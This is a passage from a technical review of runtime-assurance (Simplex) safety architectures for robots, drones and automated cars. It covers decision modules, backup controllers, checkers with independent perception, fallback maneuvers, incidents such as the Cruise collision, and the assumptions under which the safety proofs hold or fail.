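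Mission planning can then decide when to turn back without any knowledge of how navigation steers. It switches when

B ≤ E_step + E_back + E_turn + (1 + ε)E_out,

where B is the battery charge and E_out is the energy used since the power station. E_step is the most the rover can use before the next check, E_back is the energy to undo that movement, and E_turn is the energy to turn around. Engineers can replace the navigation software without changing this rule if the new version keeps the same contract.

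Phan and colleagues proved on paper that the rover never runs out of power or hits an obstacle. In their simulation, the rover turned back with 29.07 units of charge out of 100 and reached the power station with 0.07 left. They take this as a sign that the switching condition is tight. But they had set ε to zero because the simulated rover made no steering errors. A real rover with that setting would have stopped short of the station if it had used 1% more energy on the way back. The proof also assumes that the rover can stop instantly, which makes avoiding obstacles much easier.

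### Groups of robots

In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, each robot has its own primary controller, backup and decision module, which use only its own state and its neighbors' states. A barrier function measures how safe each pair of robots is, and the barrier condition limits their combined commands. The robots can't coordinate their commands, so each backup must satisfy half of the condition. If two approaching robots must together brake at 4 m/s² or more, each brakes at 2 m/s² or more. Every pair therefore remains safe if the whole group switches to backups at once.

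The equal split rules out some safe solutions. If one robot can brake at only 1 m/s² because another is close behind it, the robot in front could brake at 3 m/s² to make up the difference, but the rule cannot assign it a larger share. The proof assumes that every robot always has a command that meets its share for all its neighbors. It also assumes that the robots are identical, measure their neighbors' states accurately, and update at the same moment.

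The rule for returning control is stricter than SOTER's minimum. The backup takes over when h is smaller than the most it could fall in one control period, and gives control back only when h exceeds m times that amount, where m is a number greater than one that the designer chooses. The primary controller then keeps control for at least m periods.

The Robotarium, a laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, applies runtime assurance to code that remote users upload to control up to 20 small wheeled robots. According to *The Robotarium* (Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues, 2016), a central server runs the code and passes its velocity commands through a barrier filter more than 30 times a second. The filter changes a command only when a collision is imminent. The system controls real robots, but they weigh only 60 g each, and the safety proof assumes that they reach any commanded velocity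 instantly.

Users can bypass the filter if their program keeps damage within a permitted limit in 50 simulated runs with random errors. The simulator measures damage by adding up the kinetic energy that the robots lose in collisions. Even 50 runs without a collision would be consistent with a true collision rate of almost 6% of runs, at 95% confidence. A malicious program might also behave well in the simulator and badly on the real robots, so the guarantee against untrusted users holds only while the filter is on. Pickem and colleagues put the cost of building a robot at about $60, so allowing the bypass is a reasonable risk for them but not for a laboratory with expensive machines.

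### Tools for existing robot software

Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues rebuilt SOTER in *SOTER on ROS* (2020) to make it easier for programmers to add protected modules to ROS robots. The programmer writes the monitoring functions and controllers in C++, and the tools compile them with the decision logic into ROS programs.

In one simulation, a drone's planner had no information about the surrounding walls. The decision module checked the next one or two waypoints and sent the drone back to the middle of the area if any was too close to a wall. Checking two waypoints kept the drone farther from the walls than checking one. Because the module checks only the waypoints, it could miss a thin wall between two safe ones.

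In another simulation, two wheeled robots each had monitors for collisions, the edge of the permitted area and the battery, in that order of priority. The programmers ranked the monitors by hand, and Shivakumar and colleagues leave a systematic way to combine the monitors' decisions for future work. Both simulations are demonstrations, with no reported counts of runs or failures.

Ravaioli and colleagues' library, which builds filters using automatic differentiation, can run several filters in sequence. Each filter corrects the output of the previous one, and the last has the highest priority. A later filter can therefore undo an earlier correction. If a geofence filter turns a drone away from a boundary and a collision filter then turns it back to avoid another drone, the final command may take the drone across the boundary. SOTER prevents this conflict by forbidding modules from sharing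 output topics, so no two modules can command the same motor.

Ravaioli and colleagues tested the library by simulating one spacecraft inspecting another. They describe JAX, the Google software that calculates the derivatives, as experimental. A certified robot would therefore need separate evidence that the compiled filter is correct.

### Foundation models behind a safety layer

Some robots now use foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data. A language model can turn an instruction into a plan, and a vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot actions. In their research agenda, Zheng and colleagues propose that such models never have unconditional control of a physical system.

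In one design, perception software first builds a symbolic world model, an explicit description of objects, positions and relations that other programs can check. A monitor then tests whether the safety constraints and the system's assumptions, such as adequate sensor quality, hold. If a single action is unsafe, a shield blocks or changes it. If the assumptions fail, a verified backup takes over, for example by making a drone hover.

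Some of the monitor's thresholds have to come from testing. Engineers might measure how uncertain perception can become before landings start to fail. Zheng and colleagues stress that such a threshold rests on empirical evidence and is not a formal guarantee. A takeover rule that depends on it therefore gives weaker assurance than one based on a proved stopping distance, even if the backup is verified.

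The agenda is a proposal and reports no new experiments, but it cites two existing systems that implement parts of the design. RusTReach combines a learned navigation policy with real-time reachability. NeuroSymLand converts a drone's camera perception into probabilistic statements about the scene, and a reasoning program checks these statements before they influence the landing. Zheng and colleagues place certifiable autonomous operation in the third of four research stages, after methods for checking individual outputs and for combining evidence about whole systems.

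A main difficulty is that the world model may be wrong. If perception misses a pedestrian, every later check can pass because the pedestrian is missing from the scene being checked. For the survey drone, the planner module's check depends on the accuracy of its map. If a foundation model produced both the waypoints and the map, the same error could put a waypoint inside a building and omit that building from the map. A motion module with its own distance sensor could still stop the drone.

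If a vision-language-action model outputs motor commands directly, the planner module has no waypoint to check. The motion module can still prevent a collision, but nothing rejects a bad route before the robot gets close to danger. To restore that check, developers would have to make the model also output its intended route, and then make sure that the robot follows it.

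## Automated driving: doer, checker and fallback path

Automated cars plan several seconds ahead, so their software can reject a dangerous plan before the car follows it. The doer, a complex planner that often includes neural networks, proposes a trajectory (the positions and speeds the car should follow). The checker, a simpler program that engineers develop more rigorously, tests the trajectory against its own model of the surroundings. If the trajectory fails, a separate fallback channel brings the car to a stop. The doer is the primary controller, the fallback is the backup controller, and the checker does the decision module's monitoring.

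### Dividing the safety requirement

Checking a trajectory is easier than planning one because the doer has to predict traffic, obey road rules and keep passengers comfortable, while the checker only has to decide whether one proposed trajectory is acceptable. The checker can use conditions based on stopping distances, reachable sets or formal driving rules such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

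ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, grades requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, the strictest. Parts with higher levels cost more to develop. Through ASIL decomposition, the standard lets engineers divide a requirement between two sufficiently independent parts. They can develop the checker to ASIL D and the doer under ordinary quality management, so they don't have to show that a neural network in the doer meets ASIL D. The division isn't valid if both parts take their list of obstacles from the same network, because both will miss any truck that the network misses.

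Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024) summarizes a comparison by a working group from industry and academia. The group judged that the most suitable architectures combine a doer, a checker and a fallback, and that this pattern makes decomposition effective. It also found that keeping the parts independent is a key challenge. The group belongs to a network initiated by TTTech Auto, a supplier to the car industry, so it has some stake in the verdict.

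A checker that only shuts the doer down blocks bad commands but leaves the car with no commands. If a car is travelling at 30 m/s around a bend with a radius of 500 m and its wheels return to straight ahead, it drifts 0.9 m sideways in the first second, enough to leave a typical lane. Stopping at 4 m/s² takes 7.5 seconds and 113 m, and some working channel has to steer throughout. *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (2020) cites the resulting design rule that electronic parts without a mechanical fallback must be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a fault.

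Faults in the car can also trigger the fallback. *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) describes an architecture in which a safety channel takes over when a health monitor detects a fault in the vehicle. Such a monitor can detect a broken sensor, but the checker is still needed because a planner without a fault can still choose a dangerous path.

### Arranging the channels

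*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) models four designs for a highway pilot at SAE Level 4, where a car drives without human supervision under defined conditions. One design runs three complete driving channels and takes a vote. The other three each have a doer, a checker and a fallback, but differ in how they handle a failed checker.

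| Design | What checks the fallback's trajectory | Response if the doer's checker goes silent |
|---|---|---|
| Channel-wise | The same checker | Carry out a stored stop |
| Layer-wise | A second checker | Stop under the fallback, with its own checker still working |
| AD-EYE | Nothing | Carry out a stored stop |

Each design has two identical selectors, so one can fail without cutting off the actuators. The layer-wise design needs an extra complex component, but it still has a supervised way to stop if one checker fails. In the channel-wise and AD-EYE designs, a working doer also stops the car if the fallback fails, because the car would have no backup for the next fault.

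As a last resort, if no channel can supply an acceptable trajectory, the car follows a stored stop that it computed in advance, much as Black-Box Simplex follows its last safe plan. Like that plan, the stored stop can't react to later events, so Drago and colleagues assume it succeeds only with some probability. They count every stop by a correctly working fallback as safe, wherever the car comes to rest. This keeps the model manageable but ignores the safety of the stopping place, which is a large part of the problem on real roads.

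Two automated-driving companies have documented parts of their own designs. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021), a study with BMW, describes a nominal channel and a fallback channel, each with its own sensors and computers. Both channels can brake and steer, but only the nominal channel has the drive unit. If that channel fails completely, the car can presumably coast toward a shoulder but can't drive on to the next exit. The system has three fallback modes for different failures. *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* describes a similar design, in which arbitration logic chooses among three fallback channels according to which computer or subsystem has failed. This design avoids duplicating every part, but engineers then have to verify the arbitration logic.

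Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, describes in its public safety report a second onboard computer that runs in the background and brings the vehicle to a safe stop if the main one fails. The report also lists backup braking, steering and power. These descriptions show which failures Waymo planned for, but they don't give failure rates for the fallback.

### Choosing where to stop

When an automated vehicle cannot continue its trip, it must reach a stable stopped state called a minimal-risk condition. It gets there by a minimal-risk maneuver, either stopping in its lane or pulling over. After some faults, it can also continue for a while in a degraded mode, for example at lower speed.

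| Response | What must still work | Main hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | Brakes, steering and knowledge of the lane | Another vehicle hits the car from behind, or the car blocks an ambulance |
| Pull over | Also a view of neighboring lanes and the roadside | The car hits a cyclist or vehicle alongside |
| Continue in degraded mode | Also propulsion and enough sensing to drive | A second fault occurs with less protection left |

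*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) points out that after a fault, a car needs different remaining capabilities to keep driving than to stop. For example, a car that has lost its side cameras may be able to stop in its lane but not change lanes safely. The paper adds that designers generally don't work out the sensors, computers, network, power and actuators needed for each case as a set.

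*The Safety Shell* (2023) gives the car several complete planners to try to avoid the stop altogether. If one planner's trajectory becomes too risky, the system switches to another, and it uses the fallback as late and as little as possible. In simulated hazardous scenarios, the two-planner version kept the car driving more often than the other two-channel designs. However, when every option is dangerous, the system can't choose a planner's trajectory, even if it would do less harm than the fallback's.

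The rules differ in how closely they prescribe the fallback maneuver. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane on motorway-type roads and can prompt the driver to take over. If the driver hasn't responded after at least ten seconds, the car must turn on its hazard lights and slow to a stop, normally in its lane and with an intended deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². At that deceleration, stopping from the maximum permitted speed of 130 km/h takes 9 seconds and 163 m. Amendments agreed in 2022 raised the speed limit to 130 km/h and permitted automated lane changes. WP.29, the UN forum responsible for vehicle regulations, scheduled a vote in June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems.

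EU Regulation 2022/1426 applies to fully automated vehicles, which have no driver. It effectively requires a latched switch, because after a minimal-risk maneuver the vehicle may move again only once its own checks or a human operator have confirmed that the cause is gone. In the United States, federal safety standards don't prescribe a fallback maneuver, but California requires driverless vehicles to be able to reach a minimal-risk condition. The EU and Californian rules both set a minimal-risk condition as the goal and leave much of the choice of stopping place to the manufacturer.

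### The Cruise collision

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The analysis found that the car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and therefore moved the car out of traffic. A side camera recorded the woman's legs, but the software did not track her. Cruise had already recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 to change their response to a collision, and California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

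The fallback carried out its programmed maneuver, so the car would have passed a test of whether it could pull over. The error was the decision to start the maneuver. Once the car had stopped, staying there would have been much safer for the person underneath, although a stationary car in a traffic lane is normally a hazard. A fallback that moves a stopped car therefore needs positive evidence that the space around and under the car is clear. If the car has hit something and can't locate it, an interlock should keep the car stationary until a person has checked.

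### When a whole fleet stops

Such a cautious rule causes its own problems if many cars apply it at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service and later explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation, and that the outage had created a backlog of requests. It also reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most did not get stuck.

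A small delay can grow when many cars need help at once. Twenty operators who each answer two requests a minute can handle 40 a minute. If 400 cars reach dark junctions at about the same time and each needs an answer, the last car waits ten minutes. Testing one car at a time would not reveal this problem, because every request would get an immediate answer.

A California law, AB 1777, in effect since July 2026, addresses part of the problem. It lets emergency officials direct a company's fleet to leave or avoid an area, and lets police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. An order to leave doesn't help if a car can't move, so operators still need a way to clear stopped vehicles.

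### A checker with its own perception

A checker needs its own view of the surroundings to catch perception errors like those of the Cruise car. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviewed four fatal crashes that involved automated control and had public investigation reports. In three, the system did not detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her.

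Bansal and colleagues give the checker its own obstacle detector, which uses LiDAR and an established geometric algorithm. The algorithm separates obstacles from the ground by how steeply the measured surface rises. It doesn't classify objects, because a car has to avoid an obstacle whatever it is. Bansal and colleagues could therefore derive the minimum height at which detection is guaranteed. For an obstacle at distance x, this height is ax + b, where a and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings.

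If the checker finds an obstacle that the neural network has missed, and the car could hit it within its stopping time, the checker applies the brakes. This works only if the car can stop within the range D at which detection is certain:

v²/(2b) + vL ≤ D,

where b now stands for the braking deceleration, as in the earlier examples, and L is the computing delay. With b = 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 s and an obstacle 0.75 m high, they calculate a safe speed of up to 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h. This implies a value for D of only about 21 m, although the simulated LiDAR has a range of 100 m. On a wet road that allows 4 m/s², the limit would fall to about 13 m/s. The assumed delay is also optimistic, since the slowest measured detection and fault-handling times add up to 0.048 s. Allowing for that would lower the original limit to 17.4 m/s.

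Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public dataset, in which 7,565 labeled obstacles posed a collision risk. The automatic comparison found 163 possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to the detector splitting one object into two, leaving no real misses. The result is encouraging, but the researchers judged the doubtful cases themselves, and the scenes included no fog or heavy rain.

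They also ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stationary vehicle. One third of the runs tested the driving software alone, one third applied the brakes from the start, and one third removed the obstacle from the driving software's detections. At starting speeds below 17.71 m/s, the checker produced the same outcomes as braking from the start, the ideal response. Above that speed, more cars crashed with the checker than with immediate braking.

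The guarantee covers only missed detections of obstacles that are stationary or moving away. If the driving software detects a deer but still drives toward it, the checker releases the brakes. Bansal and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that hitting the deer may be better than swerving or stopping in front of other traffic, and that their checker can't compare these outcomes. A complete checker would therefore need a separate test of the planned trajectory.

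### Letting the checker use learned information

A checker with no information about lanes may brake for a vehicle parked safely beside the car's path. *Synergistic Simplex* (May 2026) reduces such braking by letting the checker use the neural network's lane detection. The checker still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but it only releases the throttle for one in the next lane and ignores obstacles farther away.

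The researchers simulated missed obstacles by replaying commands recorded on an empty road. They tested each design in ten runs with an obstacle in the vehicle's lane and ten with one close beside it.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

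No design, including the network alone, hit the obstacle beside the lane, but Perception Simplex failed to complete nine routes. Synergistic Simplex reduced these failures to three, though the obstacle sometimes protruded slightly into the lane. Completed trips took about 15 seconds with either checker and 10.5 seconds with the network alone, which drove faster than the guaranteed safe speed. With only ten runs per setup and no other traffic, the results demonstrate the mechanism but don't give a reliable failure rate.

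The checker can also avoid stops by sending messages to the planner. When it finds a missed obstacle, it can send the obstacle's position and request a new trajectory before braking. In a separate simulator, with a planner that could use this information, the car completed 29 of 39 routes. The first simulator's driving network couldn't accept such messages, so the two mechanisms have not yet run together.

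The safety proof allows the checker to use a learned output only if that output is independent of obstacle detection. This rules out, for example, preprocessed sensor data that the obstacle detector also uses, because one fault could then affect both the checker and the detector. The researchers treat lane detection as independent because neither lane detection nor obstacle detection uses the other's output. But both outputs come from the same end-to-end network, so an error in shared features could cause the network to miss an obstacle and misplace the lane at the same time.

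The proof does not cover such a double fault. The researchers describe the added risk as marginal, but under their formula it can be large. Suppose a lane fault alone causes a crash 10% of the time, a missed obstacle causes one 90% of the time if no checker catches it, and a lane fault misleads the checker half the time. If both faults occur, the crash probability is 10% with Perception Simplex, 50.5% with Synergistic Simplex and 91% with no checker. The benefit of fewer stops must therefore outweigh the risk of faults that affect lanes and obstacles together, and the experiments didn't measure how often such faults occur.

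### Protecting the trip as well as the car

A checker can also test whether the car can still complete its trip. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (June 2026), Tsai and Hariri add this test to a checker for simulated highway driving. The checker predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if it would endanger the car, take it into a restricted area or make a required checkpoint unreachable within the remaining budget. The fallback slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

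Each design went through 108 runs with injected faulty commands. Cars completed 44% of their missions both without protection and with a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety. The new monitor raised this to 73%. A version that checked mission rules only in the present state detected 41% of the faults but completed only 44% of missions, because it usually intervened too late. In a smaller test of 36 runs per design, a learned controller's success rate rose from 28% to 75%.

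The new monitor also rejected between 1% and 11% of feasible commands on trips without injected faults, depending on how many steps ahead it predicted. The rate varied irregularly with prediction length, with 11% at six steps and 2% at eight, and the success rates suggest that there were only about six trips per setting. These figures are too uncertain to show which prediction length is best.

Most of the remaining failures were due to the fallback. It had taken over in all 30 of the protected runs that failed, but the car still didn't complete its mission. In 24 of them the car also failed to stay safe, and 21 took place in dense traffic. Slowing down in the lane doesn't help a car reach a checkpoint it is about to miss, and it may not prevent a collision in dense traffic. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the system needs a stronger recovery controller and a way to plan new routes.

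## What the guarantee assumes and how real systems break it

The induction proof shows that a plant in its recoverable region stays there from one control period to the next. It holds only under these conditions:

1. The plant is in the recoverable region when the protection starts, and again whenever it resumes after a gap.
2. The state estimate is correct, or the decision module works with a set of states that includes the true one.
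3. The model, with its allowance for error, covers everything the real plant can do.
4. The check and any switch finish before the actuators need the next command.
5. Every command to the actuators passes through the decision module.
6. The backup runs when the module selects it and behaves as the proof assumes.
7. The constraint set excludes every state that counts as harm.

Much of the evidence on failures comes from open-source drone autopilots. Their emergency modes act as backup controllers but have no safety proof.

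### Starting inside the region

If someone switches on the car's protection 30 m from the wall at 18 m/s, the car will crash whatever the module does. Designers can reduce this risk by running the backup controller first, as Desai and colleagues do in SOTER. Every SOTER module starts with its safe node in control, and the unverified node takes over only once the robot is well inside the safe set. This still requires a starting state from which the safe node can recover, such as standstill in open space.

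The condition applies again after every gap in protection. For example, interlocks inhibit Auto GCAS during landings, and an aircraft could already be too low to recover when the protection returns. A new obstacle has a similar effect because it shrinks the recoverable region, even when the plant has operated correctly. In the Emergency-Brake Simplex simulations, about half of such cases left the plant with no proven recovery. A car can avoid this problem with stationary obstacles by driving slowly enough to stop within its sensor range.

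### Knowing the state

A decision module can calculate correctly and still give a wrong answer because its input is wrong. *Avis* (Taylor, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reviewed bug reports from 2016 to 2019 for ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used autopilots. Of 215 usable reports, 44 (20%) described software that mishandled a sensor failure, but these bugs made up 40% of those that caused a crash. Nearly half of the sensor bugs appeared with default settings, so they didn't depend on unusual hardware or weather.

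A working sensor can also mislead the module if two programs use different units. *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations* describes a tool that searched 213 open-source systems, with over 900,000 lines of code, and found inconsistent units in 11% of them. Canelas, Tabor and colleagues point out in *Is it a Bug?* that robot programmers often mix units on purpose, so some of these inconsistencies may be harmless. But Taylor and colleagues' review mentions conversion errors that sent drones to the wrong place.

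Suppose the car's distance sensor reports feet and the module expects meters. The worst-case rule applies the brakes at a reading of 35.3, when the wall is 10.8 m away, and the car hits it at 14.7 m/s. A range check would miss the error because 35.3 is a plausible distance, but a consistency check of the kind F3269 requires would catch it, because the reading would fall by 59 every second while the car travels at 18 m/s.

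A failure to notice an object is harder to detect. The Cruise car's software did not track the woman the car had hit. Perception Simplex addresses such errors by giving the checker its own obstacle detector. A module can also allow for uncertainty by checking every state that fits the sensor readings, but this approach also has limits, discussed below.

### A model that covers the real plant

Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it. For example, wheel slip and motor delay took Jäger and colleagues' robot more than 11 m off its path.

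The usual remedy is to add an allowance for error to the model and check the whole reachable set. Hobbs and colleagues warn that forecasts become more sensitive to noise as the recovery gets longer, so a slow backup needs a larger allowance than a quick one. A fixed allowance covers only the deviations engineers expected, and damage during operation can cause larger ones.

Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, designed a version of Simplex for damaged plants. They write the plant's motion as

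ẋ = Ax + Bu + f(x, t),

where A and B are the known linear model and f stands for everything the model leaves out. In an undamaged plant f is small. Their example is the inverted pendulum on a cart. A damaged wheel adds friction, which makes f larger and can invalidate the region that engineers calculated for the healthy cart.

RSimplex adds an uncertainty monitor that estimates f from the measured state and the command the plant received. Suppose the car's brakes should slow it at 5 m/s², but on a downhill slope it slows at only 4.5 m/s². The monitor attributes the missing 0.5 m/s² to f. It smooths the estimate to suppress rapid fluctuations, which delays the estimate slightly. The estimate remains valid even when the primary controller malfunctions and issues bad commands, so the monitor can still detect damage.

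The decision module switches to the backup if the estimate of f exceeds a threshold. To catch software faults, it also keeps the usual test, which switches if the plant is about to leave the recoverable region. The backup then has to work on the damaged plant, so Wang and colleagues use adaptive controllers that compensate for f. They prove that the plant stays within a known distance of an ideal model, and they calculate the recoverable region from that model and distance.

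The proof requires known limits on f and a minimum time between failures. It also assumes that no sensor or actuator fails, so it would not cover the worn brakes in the earlier example.

### Checks that finish in time

SOTER's long simulation gives the clearest evidence of a timing failure in a Simplex system. Desai and colleagues found that in all 34 crashes the decision module had switched to the safe node, but the operating system did not run that node soon enough for the drone to recover. If these crashes were in addition to the 109 successful takeovers, nearly one switch in four failed to prevent a crash.

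The safety proof did not cover this because it assumes every node runs exactly on schedule and finishes instantly. The experiments used ordinary operating-system timers, which guarantee neither. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system would prevent the crashes, but they left testing this on their drone for future work. Designers can also add the longest possible delay to the forecast, but this works only if the delay has a proven upper limit.

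A program can also run on time with old data. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) describes a robot that was supposed to replan its route every second. When an obstacle suddenly blocked its path, an error in its action-sequencing logic kept it from replanning on time, and it did not avoid the obstacle soon enough. Likewise, if a decision module's distance reading is 0.3 s old, the car at 18 m/s is 5.4 m closer to the wall than the reading indicates.

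Timestamps solve much of this problem because they let the module reject a reading that is too old, or calculate how far the plant could have moved since the sensor took it. Mehmood and colleagues store the last plan that passed so that their system does not rely on a fresh check in every period, but that plan may no longer be safe if an obstacle has appeared since.

### No route round the decision module

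When the primary controller shares a computer with the decision module and the backup, it can stop both from working without sending a bad command. It might fill the memory, occupy the processor or, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* describes, crash the operating system they both depend on.

Running the programs on separate cores of one chip does not fully isolate them from each other's faults. Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018), in *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart*, explain that the cores of most commercial chips share a lot of hardware. A fault in a core with the highest privileges can change the power and clock settings of the whole chip. According to *SafeDSE* (2026), a catalog of safety architectures, a checker can detect implausible outputs while sharing a processor with the program it checks, and putting it on a separate processor lets it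 also do so after a random hardware fault in that program's processor.

**System-Level Simplex** moves the backup and the decision module to dedicated hardware, typically an FPGA (a chip with configurable circuits), so a crash of the primary controller's computer doesn't affect them. *S3A* (2012) extends this design to cyberattacks. Its decision module monitors the state of both the computer and the plant, so it may detect an intruder before the plant starts to misbehave. According to Jagtap and colleagues, full isolation takes two separate boards, which adds cost and weight.

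**Hypervisor isolation** needs only one board. A hypervisor is a small program that runs directly on the hardware and divides it into virtual machines. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, one virtual machine runs Linux and the neural network. The other runs the monitor and the backup on a real-time operating system. It alone handles the sensors and actuators, so the network can send it proposals but can't drive the motors directly. The hypervisor also divides the cache and reserves memory bandwidth, because the network could slow the monitor down by using too much of either.

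The researchers tested the design on a pendulum mounted on a rotating arm and on a rover with a camera and LiDAR. For the pendulum, they used a Lyapunov function to calculate a recoverable region. For the rover, they set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles, because equations that cover every unsafe situation are hard to write. Isolation keeps the rover's monitor running, but it doesn't prove that the rover can recover from every state the limits allow. A hardware failure can still stop both virtual machines because they share one chip, and engineers have to trust the hypervisor.

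**Restart-based recovery** accepts that the whole computer may fail and makes sure that the plant can survive a reboot. Jagtap and colleagues use a watchdog, a hardware timer that restarts the computer unless the software resets it in time. Each control period works as follows:

1. The primary controller computes a command. The decision module checks it and stores its verdict with the number of the current period.
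2. At the end of the period, the computer reads the sensors and the backup computes its own command.
3. A small program compares the stored number with the current one. If they match, it sends the selected command to the actuators and resets the watchdog.
4. If they don't match, the module or the backup has failed or run late. The program leaves the watchdog alone, and the computer restarts from a clean copy of the software in read-only memory.

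During the restart, the actuators hold their last command. The module may accept a command only if it would keep the plant safe for one period and for a restart afterwards, and leave the plant in a recoverable state at the end of each. Suppose the car's computer takes 2 s to restart. If the network's last command was to hold 18 m/s, the car travels 37.8 m during the period and the restart before it can brake, and then needs 32.4 m to stop. The module can accept this command only if the wall is at least 70.2 m away, compared with 34.2 m without restarts. For a plant that moves quickly, a slow restart may leave no recoverable states.

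Jagtap and colleagues tested the design with injected faults on an inverted pendulum and a laboratory helicopter with three degrees of freedom. They assume that the hardware is reliable and that faults stop the trusted programs without changing what those programs compute. They also assume that the system runs without such a fault for at least one restart time after each boot. Otherwise the computer could restart repeatedly and never send the plant a new command.

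*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos, 2026) lists other shared parts that engineers should examine, including sensors, data preprocessing and development tools. Separate boards would not help if the same faulty compiler built the software for both.

### A backup that works when called

A maneuver that is safe in most situations can be dangerous in the one that triggers it. Taylor and colleagues found an example in ArduPilot. In simulation, a drone's inertial sensors failed at the end of a landing, when it was less than 2 m above the ground. The software detected the failure and started its standard emergency response, flying home using satellite navigation. Satellite navigation measures height too imprecisely for a large change of altitude so close to the ground, and the drone crashed. It could have finished landing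 instead. Taylor and colleagues note that an altitude check before the switch would have prevented the crash.

The researchers then searched for more cases by simulating sensor failures around changes of flight mode, such as from cruising to landing, because the code for handling failures often suits one mode and not the next. The search found ten previously unknown bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, two of which the developers had confirmed. It also found all five known bugs that the researchers had put back into the code, while an established method based on statistical prediction found none.

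The switch to the backup can also fail. Taylor and colleagues cite a PX4 bug in which the code for a new aircraft used the wrong interface to select the return-home mode, so the command to start the recovery was wrong even though the monitoring may have been correct. Only a test of the whole sequence, from detecting a fault to moving the motors, would reliably find such an error.

The wrong settings can disable a backup controller even if its code hasn't changed. *RouthSearch* (2025) tested autopilots with badly chosen gains, the numbers that determine how strongly a controller reacts to an error. ArduPilot's Brake mode should stop a drone as soon as possible, but with one set of position-controller gains, the drone flew in circles instead. The paper also found cases in which PX4's Hold mode and ArduPilot's return-to-launch mode malfunctioned.

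The bad gains were chosen deliberately, so the results don't show how often this happens in service. They still matter for any design that uses an existing autopilot for recovery, as NASA's Langley drone did. A safety proof covers the backup only with the settings engineers analyzed. The software should therefore store those settings where the primary controller can't change them, and compare them with the verified values before every trip.

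### Retries and states that look alike

Simplex was designed for a controller that proposes one command per period. A planner based on a language model may instead make many proposals until the monitor accepts one. In a September 2026 preprint, Wan and colleagues investigate when a safety guarantee still holds when proposals are repeated in this way, and what a monitor can achieve if its sensors can't fully determine the state. They call any source of proposals a "generator" and the monitor that admits or rejects them a "gate".

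Suppose the car is so close to the wall that only full braking is safe. The planner proposes ten milder commands in turn, and the gate tests each one against a fresh, noisy distance reading. Each test has a 5% chance of wrongly admitting its proposal. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten tests are correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the car has about a 40% chance of carrying out an unsafe command. With 50 attempts, the chance is about 92%. Retrying raises the risk even if the planner isn't malicious, because each attempt gives the gate another chance to make a mistake.

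If ten proposals are each tested with a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one error ranges from 5%, when all the tests share the same reading and fail together, to 50%, when no two ever fail together. The error rate per proposal is therefore a poor measure of the whole system's safety unless engineers also limit retries or know how the errors are related.

Wan and colleagues solve this by certifying a whole set of actions before considering any proposal. For example, the gate could take one distance reading per period and subtract a margin large enough that the true distance is shorter than the result only 5% of the time. It then permits every command that would be safe at this reduced distance. All the permitted commands are safe unless the true distance is shorter still, and the chance of that is 5% per period however many commands the planner proposes.

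They prove that this condition is exact. The highest probability that any generator selects an unsafe action equals the probability that the permitted set contains one. This covers even a generator that has access to the true state and selects the most dangerous permitted action. Here "unsafe" means that the action lacks a proof of recovery, so taking it may not cause an accident. Limiting unproved actions for every generator therefore requires certifying the set, but a system without such a limit may still avoid accidents.

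A 5% risk per period would still be far too high. The car makes ten decisions a second, and if each adds 5% to the limit on the total risk, that limit reaches 100% after two seconds. Wan and colleagues avoid this by limiting the probability of an estimation error over the whole trip. Their bound on the probability of a violation is

Γ + ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T + η.

Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the estimated set during the trip. Each ε is the probability that the gate's calculation admits something it shouldn't in that period, and η is the risk left in the design-time proof, including the proof of the backup. If the gate's calculation is deterministic, every ε is zero and the bound is Γ + η. Classical Simplex is the special case in which the state is also known exactly, so only η remains.

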